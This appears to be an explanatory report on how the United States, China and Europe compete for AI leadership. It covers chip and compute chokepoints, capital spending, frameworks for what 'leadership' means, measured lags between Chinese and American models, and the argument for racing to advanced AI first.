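# AI Leadership as a Strategic Priority: Competing Views in the United States, China and Europe

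## Background: who controls what in AI, and how it became a matter of state power

AI leadership means being ahead of other states in artificial intelligence (AI). China's government adopted it as an official goal in 2017, American administrations of both parties have pursued it, and European governments worry about depending on whoever achieves it. Some officials and scholars define leadership as having the most capable AI models, and others as having the economy that uses AI most widely. Leadership is hard to define partly because AI depends on a long supply chain that no single country fully controls.

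### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers on which an AI service depends. A chatbot is an application, the top layer. It passes a user's question to a model, a very large collection of numbers (parameters, or weights) that developers have tuned on text and other data. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre. Factories make those chips with machines that only a few companies know how to build. A layer is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they or their governments can deny it to others.

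The tightest chokepoint is near the bottom, in the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and the first Trump administration acted to keep them out of China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times to get features too fine for a single pass. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) explained that the extra passes severely reduce the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) and raise the cost of each chip. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but he thinks commercial use is probably years away.

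Most leading chip companies design chips and pay someone else to make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors on which much of the world's AI runs, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Designers depend on their manufacturers, so Huawei was in trouble when the first Trump administration cut it off from TSMC. Huawei now relies on Chinese factories, mainly SMIC's, and Chan identifies their small capacity for advanced chips as China's main bottleneck in the near term. SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers aim to raise that output fivefold within a year or two.

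Chinese designers have still taken much of their home market. Their chips made up nearly 41% of AI chip sales in China in 2025, by an estimate Chan gives, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. American restrictions on Nvidia's sales explain part of that shift, so it is weak evidence about quality. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's in speed and memory. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring many weaker chips into one large system, which uses more electricity for the same work. Nvidia also has an advantage in software, because developers have long written AI programs for its CUDA platform. Huawei has moved its newest chips closer to CUDA to make switching easier. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in November 2026 that Chinese computing power was developing faster than his company had expected, according to Yicai Global's *China’s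 Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Wu has a reason to be optimistic, since Alibaba designs AI chips and is preparing to list that business on the stock market.

Memory gets less attention than lithography, but an AI processor sits idle whenever data reaches it too slowly. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory, and a shortage has raised prices. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's capital budget to higher memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026).

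The United States has enormous influence over these lower layers but doesn't own all of them. The EUV machines are Dutch, the leading factory is Taiwanese and two of the three big memory makers are Korean. Washington needs its allies' cooperation, or enough leverage over them, to cut China off at most of these chokepoints.

American companies lead in data centres. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than half of the global market for cloud infrastructure (computing that customers rent over the internet), according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Much of Europe's computing therefore runs on machines that American companies own. The United States is weaker in electricity supply. Chan cites a projection by the International Energy Agency that US data centres' demand for power will more than double between 2024 and 2030, to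 about 9% of national consumption, while new generating plants wait for permits and grid connections. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Abundant power makes it easier for China to run Huawei's power-hungry systems, though it does not produce advanced chips.

The model layer has more competitors. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models, and in April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese ones several months or more behind. Most American developers sell access to their top models and keep the weights private, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers often publish theirs as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Only the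 very best models are a chokepoint, because the handful of companies that make them can withhold them, while somewhat weaker substitutes are free.

Applications are barely a chokepoint, because many companies can build them. In China, Alibaba and Tencent are competing with ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular AI app, according to Mint's *Alibaba’s profit dives 75% after amping up AI spending, shares fell 3%*. China also has an unusually large stock of machinery that can use AI. CSIS counts about 2 million factory robots in operation there in 2024, compared with roughly 394,000 in the United States.

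### Why compute matters for both training and use

Compute, the processing power that AI models need, connects the lower layers to the upper ones. Developers train a model by feeding it huge quantities of data and making many small adjustments to its parameters to improve its predictions. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. A laboratory with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, wait longer or try out fewer ideas.

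AI models need compute to run as well as to train. A model writes its answer in tokens, fragments of about a word or less, and the chips do a fresh round of arithmetic for each one. Longer answers therefore cost more, as do agents, which work through a task in many steps. Most software can serve one more user at almost no cost, but AI cannot. The Chinese business journalist 饶 (2026) points out in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that more users therefore do not automatically mean more profit. Alibaba's AI laboratory and applications division lost 10.5 billion yuan in July–September 2026, about three times its loss a year earlier, and the company attributed the increase partly to the cost of running its Qwen app.

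American companies face the same problem. Meta told investors in October that its Muse model was very compute-intensive to run, though it expects to improve cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft all reported more demand for AI capacity than they could supply, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that building advanced AI takes large volumes of chips and keeping it running takes large amounts of power, as reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). This division is a little too neat, since both stages need chips and power.

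A country short of chips can try to get more out of each one. Chan describes two techniques that Chinese laboratories rely on heavily. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so it has the capacity of a large model but needs less computation. Quantization stores parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory and speeds up processing but can reduce quality. These methods help explain how Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with less hardware. American developers can use them too, on far more chips, so they do not give China a lasting advantage. Anyone who downloads a free open-weight model also still needs chips to run it.

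### What the United States and China are spending

The best public measure of who is buying compute is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets. For cloud companies, that now means mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The table compares the four largest American spenders with Alibaba, one of China's largest. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom*, and the other American figures come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. Alibaba's quarterly figure comes from the financial site 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), and the dollar value of its plan comes from The Standard's *Alibaba to exceed planned AI spending and says margin is secondary*.

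| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion in 2026 |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion in 2026 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion in 2026 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion in 2026 |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | over 380 billion yuan ($56 billion) across three years |

The four American companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. In the third quarter they spent about 28 times as much as Alibaba, and nearly four times what Alibaba had announced it would spend over three years.

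Alibaba's investment plan keeps changing. The company set the 380 billion yuan figure in early 2025 and said in May 2026 that it would exceed it, without naming a new one. In September it said it would expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. On 19 November, Wu told investors that changing rules on computing power around the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term construction targets and its overall investment plan. He also said spending would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, so any cut would presumably fall mostly on later years.

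The table somewhat overstates the national gap. Alibaba is only one company, and ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei are building too. Company accounts also leave out public money, such as China's new $138 billion state venture capital fund, which has robotics among its main targets. Amazon's total includes its retail business; its cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion that quarter. Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute, since the same budget buys fewer chips when memory prices rise. But even five companies with Alibaba's budget would together have spent less than a fifth of the American total, so the gap would remain large unless the table misses a great deal of Chinese spending.

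It is less clear how long the American companies can keep up this spending. Together with Oracle, they spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value on one day in late October after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Fitzgerald nonetheless thinks a trillion dollars of combined capex is likely in 2027. Alibaba is also under pressure and does not expect its cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

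### How AI became a strategic asset, 2017–2022

Companies were investing in AI before governments began to describe it as a source of national power. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, in *Full Translation*). The plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and sets goals of keeping pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, leading in some technologies by 2025, and becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its drafters also admitted that China lagged in several areas, including high-end chips. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

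Six weeks later, at the start of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin said that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world", a line people still quote. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that Putin's other comments were less menacing. He called it strongly undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it came to lead. Russia has no commanding position in any layer of the stack, and the remark had more effect as a slogan than as a statement of Russian policy. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, opens with the remark as the moment that brought AI to the forefront of international politics.

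In the United States, the fullest early case for treating AI as a national contest came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission published its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* states, "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners urged the government to spend billions of dollars and declared that the country "must win" the AI competition with China, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Some commissioners were business executives and technologists whose industry stood to gain from the spending, though that does not make their assessment wrong.

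In a speech on 16 September, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was referring to foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", the lower layers of the stack, though people often quote the phrase as if it were about AI in general. He was explaining why the government had to rethink its export controls, the legal limits on sending goods and technology abroad. He cited the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as proof that such controls could wear down an adversary over time as well as keep technology out of its hands. The following month the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment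 for making them.

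## What "AI leadership" can mean, and the assumptions behind each meaning

Since Sullivan's 2022 speech, American officials have used the language of leadership to mean quite different things. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* gives three examples from early 2025. President Trump ordered the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Vice President JD Vance wanted American AI to remain "the gold standard worldwide". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win the AI race when he defended sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A government that wanted to keep the best AI for itself would be unlikely to sell those chips to the Gulf, so these officials can't all have had the same goal. According to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning would look like.

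### Five senses of leadership

AI leadership can mean that a country's developers make the most capable frontier model at a given time. This is the easiest kind of leadership to measure, because testers can give every model the same tasks and compare the scores. A country can lead in this sense with a single outstanding company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, thinks this definition misses China's real strength, which is its changing group of dozens of strong laboratories, compared with three frontier champions in the United States.

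A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people expect such a lead to arise. AI systems take over AI research, so the leader's models improve faster and the gap widens by itself. The leader then uses those models to develop weapons or cyberattacks that disable its opponents' defences with little loss to itself. This assumes that both steps work and that the leader stays in control of its own AI throughout. Nobody can test in advance whether a particular lead is big enough.

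Leadership can also mean using AI more widely than other countries do, across a country's own companies, public services and armed forces. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares AI with electricity, which transformed American productivity only after factories had reorganised around it, decades after the dynamo was invented (summarised in Masoud 2026, *Diffuse and Democratize*). On this view, a country could lead with models invented elsewhere.

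AI leadership can also mean supplying the AI that other countries depend on. A supplier has power over its customers only if they would struggle to replace it, so sales alone are not enough. Nvidia's chips are much harder to replace than most chatbots.

Finally, a country can lead by setting the laws, technical standards and working habits that others follow, even without a frontier model. Masoud describes the "Beijing Effect", a term from the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, in which many developing countries seek out Chinese-built digital infrastructure and increasingly copy Beijing's approach to governing data, including strong state control and requirements to store data within the country.

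Progress toward one kind of AI leadership can set a country back in another. Secrecy helps a country protect the best model, for example, but makes it harder to supply AI to everyone else. Governments therefore have to choose which kind to prioritize, and their choice depends heavily on what they expect AI to become.

### Three questions and eight possible worlds

Sullivan, a Harvard professor by 2026, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government, tried to make those expectations explicit. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Kritik Bakis reposted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), centers on three questions.

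1. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence? They mean AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, not the looser sense in which the US government now uses the word. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is excellent at some tasks, poor at others, and eventually reaches a limit for a while.
2. Is catching up easy or hard? It is easy if rivals can steal a model's weights, train well on older chips, or use distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). It is hard if a frontier model depends on things that are difficult to copy, such as hardware at scale, unusual data and experienced staff.
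3. Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on spreading existing AI and imitating breakthroughs later?

Two possible answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States would mainly do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | superintelligence | hard | racing | reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | superintelligence | hard | not racing | manage its lead and win other countries' trust |
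| Three | superintelligence | easy | racing | race defensively and prepare for wide proliferation |
| Four | superintelligence | easy | not racing | use a short lead to build defences, or hold back |
| Five | bounded | hard | racing | sustain a long contest in research and industry |
| Six | bounded | hard | not racing | use a comfortable lead for safety and prosperity |
| Seven | bounded | easy | racing | spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
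| Eight | bounded | easy | not racing | make American and allied systems the global default |

In World One, Sullivan and Feldman say, Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. Washington would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect data centres and model weights against theft and sabotage. It would also have to talk to Beijing, because neither government would want to lose control of superintelligence. An agreement to slow down would be fragile, because each side would distrust the other and could gain by cheating.

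The only difference in World Two is that China is not racing. The United States could then slow its own development until safety work caught up, and give allies secure access. Sullivan and Feldman warn that this might not last, because American success would probably lead China to start racing immediately.

World Seven needs almost the opposite strategy to World One. AI is useful but bounded, and rivals soon copy each breakthrough, so secrecy achieves little. The government would help American and allied firms build data centres and networks abroad, and companies might publish or widely license safe versions of important models. Export controls would bring less benefit and, in extreme cases, might harm the American effort. Changing two assumptions is enough to turn export controls from a vital policy into a possible mistake, so it is useful to ask people who disagree about them which world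 they think they are in.

Sullivan and Feldman do not say which world is most likely, so policymakers must estimate the odds themselves. They tell policymakers to choose a base case, test each policy against it, and then favour policies that are reversible or also work in the most dangerous worlds. They acknowledge that the three answers affect one another. Export controls can make catching up harder, and China's decision to race depends partly on how it judges the pace of AI and the difficulty of catching up. The more serious gap is that none of the three questions covers whether anyone could control superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss this risk in several worlds and suggest it as a possible future axis, but the answer already matters a great deal for whether it is worth trying to win in World One.

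### Other ways to divide the debate

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a guest commentary, distinguishes three ways to win, based on the prize sought. A government seeking military victory treats AI as a weapon and guards it closely. One seeking economic victory treats AI more like oil and tries to sell as much as possible. A hybrid approach trades access for loyalty, using export conditions to draw other countries into a sphere of influence. The commentary's example is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited which countries could import large numbers of advanced chips.

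Military victory corresponds to a decisive advantage, and the other two are versions of supplying the world. Wide use at home and rule-setting have no category of their own. The commentary also names three technical unknowns: how useful AI is to armies compared with economies, how long the best models stay ahead of their imitators, and whether advanced chips remain scarce. Only the second closely matches one of Sullivan and Feldman's questions. The scheme is less useful for judging whether China is racing, but it better explains why two governments that expect the same technology might want different things from it.

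A single document can point to more than one kind of victory. The commentary reads the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a plan to compete for market share. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Both readings are plausible, since the plan is titled "Winning the AI Race" and also encourages American exports.

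*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorts people by how fast they expect AI to change the world. Sprinters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Webster defines as human-level intelligence, very soon, and believe that the first country to get it will probably lead permanently. He puts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in this camp. Marathoners expect AI to improve one industry after another, so they care more about running models cheaply and widely than about training the strongest one. Webster considers this the dominant camp among experts in the United States and China, and places Kyle Chan in it. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and worry about overbuilding. They would rather spend money on ships and missiles.

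The skeptics have no obvious place among the eight worlds, all of which assume that AI deserves a large national effort. That is an advantage of Webster's scheme. He recommends the marathoner strategy for now, mainly because a country can scale it up or down as evidence arrives, whereas a sprint could mean scrapping major weapons programmes. In August 2025 he also thought AGI unlikely in the near term. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two American models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had seen since it began testing. Those jumps don't show that AGI is close, but they are a reason to revisit his judgement.

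Amadori and colleagues' scheme addresses whether humans can control AI, a question the other schemes treat as marginal. They call the belief in a decisive first-mover advantage the dominance doctrine. The extinction doctrine also assumes that AI will become very powerful, but holds that humans will lose control of it, so no one would win by reaching superintelligence first. The replacement doctrine is the view that AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing balance of power. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one category. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to win and also puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%.

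### How far behind Chinese models are

One of the disputed assumptions is about how quickly rivals catch up, which can be measured. Testers usually express the gap in months, by finding how long ago frontier models first matched a new model's score.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate compares open and closed models rather than countries, but the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch's plausible range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with the range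 for GPT-5.5, so the exact lag of any single model is uncertain.

UK AISI tested only cyber tasks, and in July 2026 it reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. They give less weight to the network attacks because they have fewer of those tests, and they warn against applying the results beyond cyber tasks.

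In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a less encouraging figure for Chinese developers, putting GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro across a broad set of tests.

| Measured by | Chinese model | Test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
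| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | broad set | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | leading open-weight models | broad index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber index | 6–7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the variation. UK AISI put the same DeepSeek model five months behind on short cyber tasks, but on the network attack the model did worse than one released seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But some private testers may overstate the gap because they run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade the models' performance.

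Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which is based on people's votes on models' answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly below the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, which sounds tiny mostly because it is a percentage. Kimi K2.6 is less than 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index, but that difference represents months of progress.

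The gap may also be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's less mature chips and a crackdown on distillation. Four to nine months is a reasonable summary of the evidence, and the lags in cyber fall in the middle of that range.

### One model, judged in five ways

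GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, performs about as well on cyber tasks as the best American models did six or seven months earlier.

By the best-model standard, the United States is ahead. Whether its lead is large enough depends on what the lead is for. UK AISI sees the gap as a chance for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. Half a year could be plenty, but only for companies that update their software promptly. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. Others want a lead so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and got no clear answer.

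If leadership means a decisive strategic advantage, the value of a six-month lead depends on how AI progresses and how easily rivals can copy the leader's work. If AI soon takes over AI research, the leader could use those months to get too far ahead to catch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that every month of lead will also matter for safety, because a close race would push both sides to abandon caution. Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, cited a lead of "six to nine months" to argue that every month counts. But if progress is bounded and copying is easy, Chinese developers will catch up before the United States can turn its lead into lasting power.

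The lag matters less to someone who cares about adoption at home. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build an online coffee shop, and most produced a fully working site, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The task cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, so low prices are not exclusive to Chinese models. When several models can do a job, being months ahead brings little advantage. Chinese models can also raise American adoption. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from Shanghai's MiniMax. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

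The United States is losing business as an AI supplier even though its models are better. DoorDash, Coinbase and Airbnb have adopted Chinese models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. It is less clear how much power China gains, because the American companies run these models on local servers. UK AISI notes that a user who runs a model locally sends no data back to the developer and keeps a copy that the developer cannot alter or withdraw. China could stop publishing new models but couldn't switch off the old ones, so American dependence on China is limited.

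GLM-5.3 is also a loss for an American government that wants to set the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their customers and ban those who misuse a closed model. Nobody can do that once the weights are public, and users can often remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. American safeguards on a given ability therefore work only until an open model has the same ability. Beijing has the same problem, since Z.ai cannot recall copies of GLM-5.3. China's influence over other countries' rules probably comes more from the telecoms and cloud systems it builds for them than from a model they can download and change.

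## The argument for reaching advanced AI first

American developers are several months ahead of Chinese ones in frontier models, and some people think a lead of that kind could settle the balance of power for good. They conclude that the United States, alone or with its allies, should try to reach advanced AI before anyone else does. Their argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could give the country that has it a decisive strategic advantage.
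2. A country that gets ahead can keep its lead, or the lead will grow by itself.
3. A rival is trying to get there.
4. A win by a democracy is better than a win by an authoritarian state.
5. Trying to win does not add more danger than it removes.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who accepts the first four could still want the United States to hold back, because trying to win might start a war or produce AI that nobody controls. The third premise concerns China's intentions, which experts dispute. Aschenbrenner treats it as a planning assumption and tells readers to expect a full-scale Chinese effort once Beijing sees how much is at stake.

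### Who makes the argument

Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms, or even a finished model's weights. He therefore wants Washington to lock down the AI laboratories, keep the biggest training clusters out of dictatorships, and tie the laboratories to the military and intelligence agencies. Once an American win was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on proliferation and common safety rules.

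Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar a few months later in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which calls for an "entente" of democracies. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, quotes the passage at length to attack it. The democracies would secure their chip supply, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and share its benefits with countries that backed them (the "carrot"). Eventually even the adversaries would find it better to accept the bargain than to keep competing. Amodei asks for less than Aschenbrenner does, since he wants a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one".

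By January 2026 Amodei was both more hawkish on chips and more worried about how democracies might use AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He wants democracies to achieve "predominance in powerful AI" so that they can contain autocracies, but he also wants legal limits on what democracies do with it. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic also argued that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules. That September, Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development.

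The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most official version of the argument. Its 2024 annual report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the programme's stated purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

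Some of these advocates have money at stake. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the loudest supporters of the argument are AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public funding. This only partly describes Amodei, who also asks for transparency laws and thinks some binding government action will be necessary. Still, several of the factual claims below come from companies that would benefit if governments believed them.

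### Could advanced AI be decisive?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (in the stricter sense) could give as great a military advantage.

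Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. An American advantage would be decisive only if the United States could prevent almost all retaliation, since a few surviving missiles could destroy whole cities. Aschenbrenner thinks this is likely. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Amodei is less sure, but he also raises the possibility of influence operations against the people who run the weapons and cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

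A country with a better model may not be able to turn it into better weapons quickly. Graylin points out that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work, and cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model for recent operations against Iran. A government could waive its certification rules in an emergency, which weakens this objection. Manufacturing delays are harder to avoid, because drones have to be built as well as designed. Aschenbrenner's answer, that robots will build them, assumes a revolution in robotics as well as in AI. Cyberattacks need no factories, but against a nuclear state they would have to disable its most carefully protected forces.

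Amodei doesn't claim to know that any of this would work, but he says the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. This makes his version of the first premise much easier to defend, because even a modest chance of permanent domination by a dictatorship is worth a lot of effort to avoid. But the same reasoning applies to other unlikely catastrophes, including a war that the race provokes or a loss of control over AI.

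### Would the lead last, or grow?

The United States has held a potentially decisive technology before, but its monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that many of the bomb's developers had expected the advantage to last. He thinks American nuclear diplomacy eventually did more to defeat the Soviet Union than nuclear superiority did.

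Aschenbrenner and Amodei think AI differs from a bomb because it could design its own successor, which could design the next. People call this loop an intelligence explosion.

By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei said that month that AI's programming was "already substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress, and that within one or two years a generation of AI might build the next one by itself. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

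These figures come from a developer, and they measure how much code AI writes, not how fast research goes. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because people would still have to choose ideas, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results. Experiments also need chips, and faster coding doesn't produce more of them. The 2026 evidence is good reason to think that AI speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that the loop has closed or soon will.

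If AI could improve itself in a closed loop, a lead would grow in ability but not in time. Suppose that Chinese developers are six months behind, and that AI makes research five times faster for any developer that reaches a certain level. The American leader gets there first. In the six months before the Chinese developers arrive, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace, so the gap in ability becomes five times as large. Then the Chinese developers speed up too, and they are still six months behind. To keep its advantage, the leader has to do something decisive in those six months or find a way to slow its rival.

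This is demanding by Aschenbrenner's own numbers. A century of military progress in a decade is a speed-up of about ten, so a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress, which matches the gap in the Gulf War. The four to nine months that testers have measured between American and Chinese models would equal only about three to eight years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is very fast, because the leader might have superhuman hackers when its rival has only human-level ones. That is possible, but it depends on the fastest scenario, not the Gulf War comparison.

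A shortage of chips is the factor most likely to slow the follower down. Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never*. If AI researchers need chips for their work, a country with far fewer chips would get a smaller speed-up from the same model and would fall further behind. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by smuggling chips and using American ones in foreign data centres. The hardware lead therefore protects the lead in models only if governments can close those routes.

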